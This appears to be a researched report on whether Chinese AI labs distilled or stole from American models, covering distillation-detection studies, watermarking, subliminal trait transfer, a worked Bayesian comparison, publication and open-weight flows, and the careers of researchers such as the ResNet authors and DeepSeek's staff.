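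In the second test, a judge model rates from 1 to 5 how closely another model's answers resemble those of GPT-4o:

| Model | Country | Similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | United States | 3.63 |
| Doubao-Pro | China | 3.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | 3.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | United States | 3.88 |
| GLM-4-Plus | China | 4.05 |
| Phi-4 | United States | 4.05 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 4.10 |
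| Qwen-Max | China | 4.17 |
| GPT-4o, earlier version | United States | 4.24 |

Lee and colleagues' own data give good reason to doubt their reading of high scores as signs of distillation, though the ranking fits what we know about Phi-4. We know that DeepSeek distilled its 32-billion-weight student model from R1, yet the student scored only 3.77 for similarity to R1 on a set of mathematics questions. Claude scored 4.11 for similarity to GPT-4o on questions from the same collection. A reliable measure of distillation should have scored the known student well above Claude.

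The identity scores also depend heavily on post-training, which cut the share of attempts in which the model gave a false identity from 28.8% to 8.2% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 21.1% to zero for Qwen2.5-72B. Llama, the American model, had the higher rate both before and after.

About 32% of Qwen-Max's false identities involved Claude. In these replies, Qwen-Max first refused to play a role and then said it was Claude, and Claude gave strikingly similar replies to the same kind of prompt. This finding is more persuasive because ordinary web text could easily supply the name but is less likely to supply the whole pattern.

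### Finding the teacher

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspect model with an earlier model from the same developer. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped to fund the study. They measure how well each model predicts a possible teacher's text:

score = earlier model's loss − later model's loss

Suppose the loss on R1's text falls from 1.00 to 0.70 between the two models, while the loss on Claude's text falls from 0.90 to 0.85. The scores are 0.30 for R1 and 0.05 for Claude, so R1 is the more likely teacher.

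This method picked the right teacher for all 19 small models that Rawat and colleagues had trained themselves, and for seven public models trained on R1's answers. It did worse at determining whether the teacher was among the candidates at all. When they removed the true teacher from the list and had not calibrated the test on that teacher, they wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. When they used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, accuracy on the public models fell to zero. The most serious accusations involve copying from leading American models, most of which hide their reasoning, so the method is least reliable in those cases.

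Rawat and colleagues also tried their method on R1. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the possible teachers. But they compared R1 with a much older and smaller DeepSeek model, so everything DeepSeek had added since then would affect the result, including the chatbot answers it admits were in its web data. R1's base model would have been a better comparison. The same method ranked R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview as the most likely teachers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Rawat and colleagues had no suitable earlier model for that comparison and called the result highly uncertain.

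*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text that models write. It replaces each word with its part of speech, counts short sequences such as "noun, verb, adverb", and checks whether the suspect model's patterns are unusually close to those of one candidate teacher. Jang and colleagues tested it on twelve public models that developers had made by further training models distilled from R1, mostly without using more of R1's answers. The method traced all twelve back to R1, which makes it harder for a lab to hide distillation behind later reinforcement learning. However, it confuses the teacher with closely related models, and enough later imitation training can hide the traces of an earlier teacher. Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect a teacher does not show that a lab didn't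 use one.

Researchers have less experience with companies that try to evade detection. *Stemma* (2026), a test that compares models through their answers, assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to defeat it. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tested another method on 455 models, but none had more than 3 billion weights.

American companies could make detection easier by marking their models' answers in advance. A watermark slightly favours certain word choices according to a secret key, and a student model trained on the text picks up the bias. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), a new detector caught 45% of 1,200 students at a threshold that allows one false alarm in a thousand, while an older method caught 1.3%. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) goes further by choosing the words that should be easiest to detect in a student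 later. Neither approach helps with answers collected before the marking began, and paraphrasing can weaken a watermark.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student model can also inherit traits that its training text never mentions, an effect called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and have it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes starts to prefer cats too. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes the same effect with owls.

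Subliminal learning may be a poor way to catch distillers, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, and Claude and a Chinese model normally would not. If a Chinese model did reliably pick up Claude's preferences from lists of numbers, that would be a reason to suspect shared weights. The effect may also be less general than it first seemed, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights.

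Traits pass more easily between unrelated models through ordinary answers. *Imprinting* (2026) found that student models picked up a teacher's general attitude, such as how it balances caution against practicality, from correct answers to normal tasks. Other properties can't be used to tell whether a model had a teacher. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), one measure of how models represent truth was 0.831 both for a small Llama model that Meta had distilled and for a similar model with no teacher.

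### Weighing the findings

Suppose that before any tests we think there is a 60% chance that a Chinese lab trained a model without copying, a 35% chance that it distilled an American model and a 5% chance that it started from stolen weights. The numbers are invented, as are the probabilities of each finding in brackets, which are in the same order. Each row starts from the original estimate:

| Finding | Independent | Distilled | Stolen weights |
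|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Occasionally gives another model's name (50%, 70%, 70%) | 52% | 42% | 6% |
| Nearly always says it is Claude (5%, 30%, 30%) | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Phrasing test picks out Claude (5%, 80%, 80%) | 9% | 80% | 11% |
| Weights match (0.01%, 0.01%, 90%) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Weights do not match (99.99%, 99.99%, 10%) | 63% | 37% | 0.5% |

The occasional wrong name barely changes the odds, because it is common in all three cases. The phrasing test makes independent work much less likely, but distillation remains seven times as likely as stolen weights, as at the start. Only the comparison of weights distinguishes distillation from stolen weights.

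None of these findings would reveal a stolen algorithmic secret. Suppose the 60% consists of a 50% chance that the lab used only its own and published ideas and a 10% chance that a spy gave it a crucial idea. In either case the lab would train its own weights and write its own training data, so the test results would be the same. The odds between the two cases would stay at five to one in every row of the table.

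### Records that would tell us more

A lab accused of copying weights could best defend itself with dated training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* reports that the fingerprint of the starting weights was recognisable at every checkpoint, so an auditor could check that a lab's earliest checkpoints and its finished model belong to the same run. Huawei could probably have settled the Pangu dispute this way.

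Records of the experiments before the main run would be better evidence of whether a lab used stolen secrets. A lab that discovers a method usually has failed versions, small trials and ablations, which are tests that remove one component to see how much it contributed. A lab that got a tip may have gone almost straight to the right settings. A lucky guess or somebody else's paper could produce an equally short record, so the dates of the experiments also matter. DeepSeek's earlier papers make part of such a record public, but they leave out most of the failures.

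Labs that put so much effort into collecting Claude's answers have probably also run ablations on them, which would show how much distillation helped.

Seized files could link stolen material to its use. If investigators found an unpublished OpenAI document on a Chinese lab's server, and the lab had changed its training code to match the document a few days after receiving it, they would have evidence that none of the court cases has produced. To judge how much the theft helped, they would still need to know how close the lab already was to finding the method on its own.

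A defector who had worked on the model might tell investigators whether it was stolen. She could say what the team had tried, what it planned to try next and who suggested the idea that worked. She might also exaggerate to please her new hosts, so her account would be most useful where investigators could check it against dated files.

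## The public record: papers, open model weights and China's share of research

Testing a finished model would not reveal a stolen idea, but labs have no need to steal ideas that are already published. Before 2023, American companies published most of the main ideas behind today's language models, and Meta gave away whole models. Chinese labs could get much of what they needed by reading papers and downloading models. The leading American labs then stopped publishing their main methods, so the years since are a better test of whether Chinese labs needed spies.

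### What Chinese labs could read and download

Researchers at Google and OpenAI described the core methods of current Chinese models in public papers:

| Method | What it does | Key publication |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Lets a model draw on all the earlier text when it predicts the next token | Google, 2017 |
| Mixture of experts in language models | Uses only some of the weights on each token | Google, 2017 |
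| Learning from human feedback | Trains a model towards answers that people prefer | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 |
| Scaling laws | Predict how much a model improves with more weights, data and compute | OpenAI, 2020 |
| Chain of thought | Gets a model to reason step by step before answering | Google, 2022 |
| Grouped-query attention | Reduces the memory a model needs to generate text | Google, 2023 |

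Chinese labs combined these methods with methods from other Chinese labs. According to *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a report by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, Alibaba used both Google's grouped-query attention and DeepSeek's GRPO in its Qwen 2.5 models.

Some of the papers saved their readers a lot of experiments. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI lab, trained more than 400 models to find out how large a model should be for a given amount of compute. The answer was to use about 20 tokens of text per weight. At about six operations per weight per token, a lab with *C* operations should choose this number of weights:

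*N* = √(*C* / 120)

For 10²⁴ operations, the rule gives about 91 billion weights and 1.8 trillion tokens. DeepMind published the rule, so any lab in China could read it for free. The rule fits in one sentence and would have been well worth stealing if DeepMind had kept it secret. Labs have since moved to smaller models trained on more tokens per weight, because smaller models are cheaper to run. DeepSeek trained V3 on 400 tokens per active weight.

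Chinese developers also got their tools from public sources. Most write their training code with PyTorch or TensorFlow, free software that American companies created. The German think tank MERICS searched Gitee, a Chinese site for sharing code, and found more than 10,000 results for each but only 684 for Huawei's alternative. Chinese labs also train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that American labs use too.

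Chinese companies have also built on open-weight models. Meta released its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023, and the weights soon leaked publicly. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* names two Chinese companies, Baichuan and 01.AI, that used Llama's architecture for their own models. A company that copies an architecture still has to gather data and train the model, but it starts with a design known to work at that size and can check its progress against the original. A less ambitious company can skip most of the training by adapting Meta's weights.

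Shared designs show that Chinese labs used the public record heavily, but not that it was their only source. This evidence supports a slightly weaker claim than MERICS's conclusion that China's success with language models rests on its access to the global open-source community.

### The copycat label

Hannas and Chang reached a similar view in 2019. They judged that China's main ways of acquiring foreign AI were not illegal and that its reputation as a copycat was overstated. They thought China had combined foreign ideas with its own research into a system that worked well, and that Americans were wrong to expect a permanent lead in creativity.

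They distinguished creativity that produces fundamental breakthroughs from creativity that rearranges existing knowledge. In their view, China excels at the second kind, which accounts for most of science. DeepSeek fits this description quite well. MERICS attributes DeepSeek's breakthrough to combining existing techniques in ways that cut computing costs, although the company also invented some of its own.

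The cultural part of Hannas and Chang's argument is weaker. They drew on broad claims about Chinese and Western traditions of thought, but also wrote that the Chinese diaspora and international science had made it mostly meaningless to discuss what "China" can do. Their more practical points are more convincing. A country that invests in science on China's scale will have some successes, and a country can profit from an invention wherever it was made.

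The study's judgement about legality is not based on a comparison with espionage, since an endnote excludes documented cases of spying, "if they exist at all", from its scope. Its category of illegal transfers is also broader than American trade-secret law, because it includes reverse engineering. The study is good evidence that China had many open ways to learn about AI and used them energetically, but it can't be used to estimate how much spying added.

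### After American labs stopped publishing

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose such details for some of their largest models. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and six of the top 100 of 2024.

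Before this change, a Chinese lab could use the best American methods without any secret source. Afterwards it had to find equivalents, work them out from hints, read about them elsewhere, or get them covertly. A lab that did none of these would have fallen behind quickly. If better algorithms halve compute needs every eight months, a lab still using the methods of March 2023 would by January 2025 have needed this many times the compute of an up-to-date one:

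2^(22/8) ≈ 6.7

DeepSeek was not in that position, since it probably trained R1 with far less compute than OpenAI used for o1. Several of the newer methods it used came from its own papers.

Chinese labs matched several American models within months:

| American model | Chinese model | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Yi-Large preview (01.AI), May 2024 | Just over 2 months |
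| GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 7 months |
| o1 preview, September 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba), November 2024, somewhat weaker | 11 weeks |
| o1 preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

The Yi comparison comes from Recorded Future, which used ratings from a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. On this measure, Chinese models were mostly three to six months behind between January 2024 and early 2025. Votes are an imperfect measure of ability, since people in the 2023 ChatGPT imitation experiments rated answers highly for their style. Recorded Future also puts R1 less than three months behind o1, but its own dates for the two models are four months apart. The gap would be 34 days if counted from OpenAI's December update of o1.

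The table compares only results, and a lab can match another's results with a different method. OpenAI has never published the full method behind o1, so outsiders can't check whether DeepSeek found the same one. They also can't list the other secrets American labs hold or tell which of them Chinese labs now have.

For reasoning models, at least, OpenAI gave plenty of hints about its methods. It said that it had used reinforcement learning and published several complete examples of o1's reasoning, in which the model tried an approach, identified a mistake and started again. Customers paid for the hidden reasoning by the token, so they could see how long it was. A good researcher could infer from this what behaviour to look for and roughly how much text it took. Someone who already had a suitable training algorithm, as DeepSeek did, would have known what to try next.

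Rumours also helped. In mid-2023, people in the industry were saying that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. OpenAI had not confirmed this, but Google had published papers on the design that anyone could use to try it. Such a rumour may start with an employee who says too much, and it can save a rival months of work without any foreign state being involved.

One company's secrecy also matters less when others keep publishing. In 2024 Meta released a long paper on how it had trained Llama 3.1, a model it considered competitive with GPT-4o. Chinese labs, universities and non-profit institutes published their methods too. A secret can give an American lab a lasting advantage only if none of these groups discovers and publishes it.

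Pre-training data is a better place to look for stolen knowledge, because a product reveals little about the mixture of text used to train it. If spies had given DeepSeek OpenAI's data recipe, we might expect DeepSeek's models to do well on factual knowledge, but this is where they were furthest behind. R1 matched o1 in mathematics, for which OpenAI had given many hints, but did much worse on obscure facts. This pattern fits a lab learning from public clues better than one with a source inside OpenAI. The evidence is modest, because factual knowledge also depends on model size, and a spy might have passed on something else.

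Chinese labs have not fallen further behind despite continued American secrecy. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best American models by three to six months in 2026, the same gap Recorded Future estimated for Chinese models in May 2025, though the two used different measures. Aschenbrenner had expected unpublished American advances to add up to a large lead unless they leaked. Either they did leak, or Chinese labs found equivalents about as fast as American labs found the originals. Both explanations are consistent with Recorded Future's view that Chinese companies have made real innovations and that China will almost certainly continue its economic espionage.

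### Counting papers and patents

Chinese labs are more likely to have found equivalents on their own if China has many good AI researchers. People usually try to show that it does by counting papers and patents. In the table, the figures for the NeurIPS conference come from Recorded Future, those for the ICLR conference from the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), and the rest from Stanford HAI.

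| Measure | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations of AI papers | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 2021 | 33 | 64 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Papers accepted at NeurIPS | 2021–24 | Over 3,700 | 7,479 |
| ICLR papers, full credit to every institution | 2026 | 44% | 32% |
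| ICLR papers, credit split between institutions | 2026 | 28.1% | 28.3% |
| Share of AI patents granted | 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of citations of AI patents | 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable AI models | 2025 | 30 | 50 |

China publishes more AI papers, but the United States still leads in the most influential ones. That lead shrank from 31 papers to five in three years.

The exact numbers depend heavily on definitions. Stanford HAI counted English-language papers and could not assign a country to 39% of them. Excluding those papers raises China's share from 17.8% to 29%. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) describes a study by Daniel Hook, who runs the research technology company Digital Science. Hook credited China with more than 40% of the world's citation attention in AI, about twice Stanford HAI's figure. But he counted about 60,000 AI publications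 worldwide in 2024, while Stanford HAI counted about 258,000, so they evidently defined AI research differently. Both found that China published about as much as the United States and Europe combined.

China's share of ICLR papers can depend heavily on the counting method. Suppose four Chinese universities write one paper together and an American university writes another alone. China has 80% of the total if every institution gets full credit, but 50% if the institutions on each paper share the credit. Dmytro Lopushanskyy's chart, which spread on social media, gave every institution full credit and put China well ahead. When Lopushanskyy split the credit, the two countries were level. The 44% figure also covers only the 50 institutions with the most papers.

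China's position at NeurIPS has improved since the period in the table. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found that China had become the largest contributor to the conference and that its contribution was growing faster than any other region's. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, which used data from the same group, reported that Tsinghua University in Beijing had the most accepted papers in 2025, with Google second. The best Chinese work is also of high quality. A team from ByteDance and Peking University won a best-paper award at NeurIPS in 2024.

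The Economist gives two reasons why these counts may overstate China's strength in research. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and America's best researchers increasingly work in labs that keep their results secret. American secrecy could also explain part of China's rise among the most-cited papers. Between 2021 and 2024 the American total fell by 18 and industry's worldwide total fell by 11. Some of the American decline may reflect work that companies did but didn't publish.

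Patents are poorer evidence. Standards differ between countries, and 44% of China's AI patents receive no citations in ten years, compared with 19% of American ones. Citations are also biased, because inventors mostly cite patents from their own country. Still, American patent filings cite Chinese patents often, and much more than Chinese filings cite American ones. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese inventors only follow American ones, though it may partly reflect different citation habits.

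Another popular figure has little to do with AI. Xinhua's *China remains world's top contributor to high-quality research* (2026) reports that China's output in the Nature Index grew by 22.4% between 2024 and 2025. The index covers the natural, health and social sciences, so a paper on batteries counts as much as one on language models.

### Why papers are not models

Even a perfect count of papers would be a poor measure of a country's ability to build a frontier model. Academics wrote 68% of AI papers in 2024, while companies built 92% of the notable models of 2025 and universities built just one on their own. The engineering that separates a good model from a mediocre one mostly goes unpublished, including how to filter trillions of tokens, keep thousands of chips running for weeks, and judge which promising papers to ignore.

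The count of notable models is closer to what we want to know, and China has about 60% as many as the United States. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a web summary of the same survey, gives different totals, 35 for China and 59 for the United States, but almost the same ratio. These counts treat minor and major models equally. They also include models that may have been developed partly through distillation, so they are a better measure of what Chinese companies can release than of what they can invent.

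The publication record establishes that China had a large and capable research community before any American lab had language-model secrets worth stealing. China overtook the United States in highly cited AI papers in 2016, a year before Google published the Transformer, according to figures MERICS cites from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Hannas and Chang also worked. A considerable share of China's highly cited papers had American co-authors, but much of its gain on the United States came from papers without them.

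Joint research is an open route for knowledge, and co-authors hear about results before publication. Hook found that China was the main foreign partner in AI research for the United States, Britain and the European Union. Yet Ling, in *China is churning out AI research but ‘decoupled’ from global networks*, reported that Chinese researchers were less connected to those in other countries than American, British or German researchers were. Both findings can be true because China publishes so much that even a small share of its papers makes it other countries' largest partner.

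### Knowledge flowing to the United States

American developers now learn from Chinese models too. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the open-weight model Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company had trained it partly on data from other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines did the pre-training itself, on 45 trillion tokens. It used the other models' data to start post-training, then used most of the post-training compute for reinforcement learning, according to Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes*. The newsletter weijinresearch reports in *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* that Inkling's mixture-of-experts design came from DeepSeek-V3.

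Inkling's developers also used Muon, the algorithm for adjusting weights that DeepSeek adopted for V4. Keller Jordan, working in the United States, published Muon in 2024, and the Chinese company Moonshot published changes in 2025 that made it work for training large language models.

Inkling is one of several cases. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 on reasoning generated by Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models. Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon offered DeepSeek's R1 to their customers soon after its release, and by December 2025 Thinking Machines was letting its customers adapt Moonshot's Kimi K2, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

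The use of Chinese designs is good evidence that Chinese labs produce original work, because an American company that could choose any published architecture would have no reason to pick DeepSeek's unless it was good. The use of Kimi's answers is much weaker evidence. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, as Anthropic's accusations suggest, Thinking Machines may have learned from Claude indirectly.

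Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that this detour has become normal. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, while Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so American companies can lawfully learn from Kimi but not from Claude. Sequoia says distillation doesn't fully explain China's lead in open models but helps Chinese labs close the last and most expensive part of the gap to the frontier. It doesn't measure how much distillation contributes. Sequoia wants American labs to sell training rights to American companies, and it would profit from this change because it invests in AI start-ups.

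Sequoia cites figures showing that Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Adaptations range from commercial products to students' weekend projects, and the count excludes closed models such as GPT and Claude. The figures show that people modify Qwen more than any other open model, but they don't measure how capable it is.

The leading American labs no longer publish their methods, so outsiders don't know how much they have taken from Chinese papers. They have good reason to read DeepSeek's. If they have adopted its ideas, Chinese openness has sped up the leaders and lengthened the frontier lag. That openness may not last. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including some unreleased ones.

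## Careers: where the people who build Chinese AI learned their trade

Papers leave out much of what it takes to build a good model, and engineers usually learn the rest from colleagues. Several people who now lead Chinese AI companies learned it lawfully at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Others studied or worked in the United States and then returned to China. These careers could explain part of China's progress without any spying, although some people who change jobs may take secrets with them.

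### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft founded the laboratory in 1998 and renamed it Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) three years later. In its announcement, Microsoft (1998) promised to work closely with the Chinese government and universities and to help China develop a strong IT industry. Kai-Fu Lee, its first head, planned to draw on Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which by Microsoft's count had more than 3,500 doctoral-level computer scientists and students.

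MSRA's researchers worked on computer vision, speech, graphics and language. Microsoft's *Growing a generation of computer scientists* puts their output at more than 5,000 papers by mid-2018. Thousands of students have worked there as interns, some while doing a doctorate that MSRA ran jointly with a Chinese university. Interns could watch good researchers choose a problem, set up an experiment and decide when to give up. Researchers rarely explain in their papers how they do these things.

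Lee later founded 01.AI, one of the companies that borrowed the architecture of Meta's Llama. Jiang Daxin spent more than 16 years at MSRA before co-founding StepFun in 2023, according to The Wire China. StepFun is one of the six companies that American agencies accuse of distillation. Pandaily's *Microsoft Global Partner Jiang Daxin Starts A Large-scale Modeling Business* reports that Zhou Ming, a former deputy head of MSRA, also has his own AI start-up. Zhang Hongjiang, another of MSRA's founders, later founded the state-run Beijing Academy of AI, according to LabIndex's *Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江)*.

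A list of successful alumni can overstate MSRA's importance, because it recruited some of the best students in China and many of them would have done well without it. But its influence also reached people who never had a permanent job there. *DeepSeek and AI Innovation* (Allen, 2025) identifies 13 supervisors and mentors of DeepSeek researchers, four of whom worked or had worked for Microsoft. In an article by Microsoft, one of its own staff called the alumni network "one of our greatest contributions to Chinese R&D".

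Other foreign companies did research in China. IBM opened a laboratory in Beijing in 1995 and Google announced an AI centre there in 2017, though neither seems to have trained as many future leaders of Chinese AI.

As relations between the United States and China worsened, Microsoft's leaders debated what to do with MSRA, the New York Times reported in January 2024. MSRA had already denied rumours that it was moving to Canada, according to Pandaily. Microsoft has kept the laboratory in Beijing and Shanghai, but MSRA's *About us* page now also lists Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong. Closing the Chinese sites today would probably do little to slow China's AI progress, because MSRA's alumni already train other people.

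### The four authors of ResNet

MSRA's best-known work is a 2015 paper on deep residual networks, or ResNet. Neural networks with many layers had been hard to train because the signal that tells each layer how to change gets weaker as it travels back through the network. If every layer passed on 90% of the signal, only about 0.5% would be left after 50 layers. The paper's authors gave each block of layers a shortcut:

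output = *x* + *F*(*x*)

Here *x* is the block's input and *F*(*x*) is the change the block computes. Because *x* also passes through unaltered, the signal has a path on which it does not fade. Transformers use the same shortcut, so almost every current language model depends on it. The South China Morning Post reported that, by Nature's count, ResNet is the most cited paper published since 2000, with 103,756 to 254,074 citations depending on the database.

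The authors' degrees come from the Future Science Prize's *2023 The Mathematics and Computer Science Prize Laureate*:

| Author | Education | After MSRA |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiming He | Tsinghua; doctorate in Hong Kong, 2011 | Facebook's AI laboratory, 2016; MIT, 2024 |
| Jian Sun | Xi'an Jiaotong University | Megvii, a Chinese computer-vision company, until his death in 2022 |
| Shaoqing Ren | University of Science and Technology of China; joint doctorate with MSRA, 2016 | Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company that he co-founded; then the Chinese carmaker NIO |
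| Xiangyu Zhang | Xi'an Jiaotong University; joint doctorate with MSRA, 2017 | Megvii; then StepFun, as chief scientist |

Ren and Zhang worked on the paper as interns, according to Microsoft. None of the four had a degree from an American university, and three of them made their careers in China. Microsoft paid for their work and let them publish it, so Chinese and American labs could use it at the same time. Kaiming He, the only one who left, had trained at Microsoft's laboratory in China. According to his web page, he then spent eight years at Facebook. He now also works for Google DeepMind.

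### Where top researchers study and work

Studies of larger groups mostly look at researchers who publish at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. The think tank MacroPolo traced samples of these researchers for 2019 and 2022, and published the second round as *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). MacroPolo has since closed, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* continues the series for 2025. Both count researchers as Chinese in origin if they earned their first degree in China.

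| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese in origin | 29% | 46–47% | 57% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
| Chinese-origin authors working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The ranges for 2022 reflect small differences between publications. The three years are also less comparable than they look. The 2019 sample had 675 people. For 2025, the Carnegie researchers traced more than 10,000 of 25,677 authors, using careers the authors had reported on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). People who fill in their whole career there may differ from those who don't. The conference also accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so its authors are a less exclusive group.

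American secrecy distorts these figures, as it does counts of papers. Google employed more of these authors than any other institution in 2022. In 2025 the top three were Peking University, Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST, perhaps partly because Google's researchers publish less. But the change in China's favour is too large for secrecy alone to explain.

Carnegie also found 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. The ratio covers all those living abroad, not only those who moved that year, so it would stay high for years even if everyone stopped moving.

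The 69% of Chinese-origin authors who work in China include both people who never left and people who returned. In a separate count by The Economist, nearly 70% of authors with a first degree from China were there in 2025, and about 60% had stayed for further study, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. This suggests that roughly a tenth of the group studied abroad and returned, or about one in seven of those now in China. The share is higher if some of those who stayed for further study left afterwards, and lower if some went straight from their first degree to a job.

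### Who went back

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up the 100 people in the 2019 sample with a first degree from China who were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true rate of return to China could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The sample also leaves out everyone who had returned to China before 2019.

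A country can benefit a great deal from returnees even if nearly everyone stays abroad. One of the ten who returned was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, in 2023. He took his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he led widely cited papers with some of the field's most influential researchers. Of the other nine, one founded a start-up, two took senior posts at large Chinese technology companies and five became professors.

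Yang learned his trade mainly at a university, where researchers normally publish what they find. Someone who leaves a frontier lab is more likely to know unpublished things. In early 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist that December. There is no public evidence that either took secrets, and both were experienced enough to be valuable without them.

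By July 2026 people were calling such moves a "reverse brain drain", according to a Hebrew-language article on the Israeli news site ynet (2026). The phrase suggests a larger flow than the figures do. That month the South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) listed a Nobel laureate and the creator of a plant-identification app, but it is weak evidence about AI labs because it covers all of science.

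Chinese and American policies now both favour China in recruiting researchers. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers them large grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Stan reports that the administration has proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

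### The people behind DeepSeek's papers

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of everyone listed as an author on DeepSeek's five main papers up to February 2025. They took past employers and universities from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update adding the papers on V3.2 and V4.

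| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

More than half of these people seem never to have studied or worked abroad. Of the 49 with American ties in the first study, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. But not all the authors are researchers. DeepSeek's paper on V3 credits 148 people with research and engineering, 30 with labelling data and 17 with business and compliance.

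A bigger problem is that OpenAlex often mistakes several people for one. Zegart and Johnston count DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among the people who moved back and forth between China and the United States. But Allen notes that both of Liang's degrees are from Zhejiang University, and Liang made his career in China. The American institutions that supposedly employed or trained DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a fuel cell manufacturer, which are unlikely places to learn to build language models.

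Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked the catalogue against the publications of 2,700 scholars in China, the United States and Europe, and found that it had trouble telling apart people with the same name. Under "zhang, zhiguo", for instance, they found three unrelated sets of institutions, probably belonging to three different people. Chinese names are particularly difficult because many different ones look identical in Latin letters. In *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026), a user of the catalogue describes an author whose record seems to include the work of a biomedical researcher.

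Such mistakes mostly give people foreign jobs they never had, so the true share of DeepSeek authors who never left China is probably higher than 54%. But someone who took a master's degree abroad without publishing anything there would be wrongly counted as trained only in China, which is an error in the other direction.

The mistakes also undermine Zegart and Johnston's finding that the authors with American ties were the most accomplished. These authors averaged 2,168 citations, about twice the average for the whole group. But when the catalogue merges two people, the combined record lists more countries and more citations, so the real difference could be much smaller.

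The two studies differ even on the career histories of DeepSeek's core team. In the first, 14 of the 28 core members with known careers had only ever been at Chinese institutions. In the update, ten of 31 had. The core team is the people who worked on every paper, so it should be the same 31 people in both studies. It is very unlikely that four or more of them gained foreign experience within a year while still working on DeepSeek's models, so the records probably changed.

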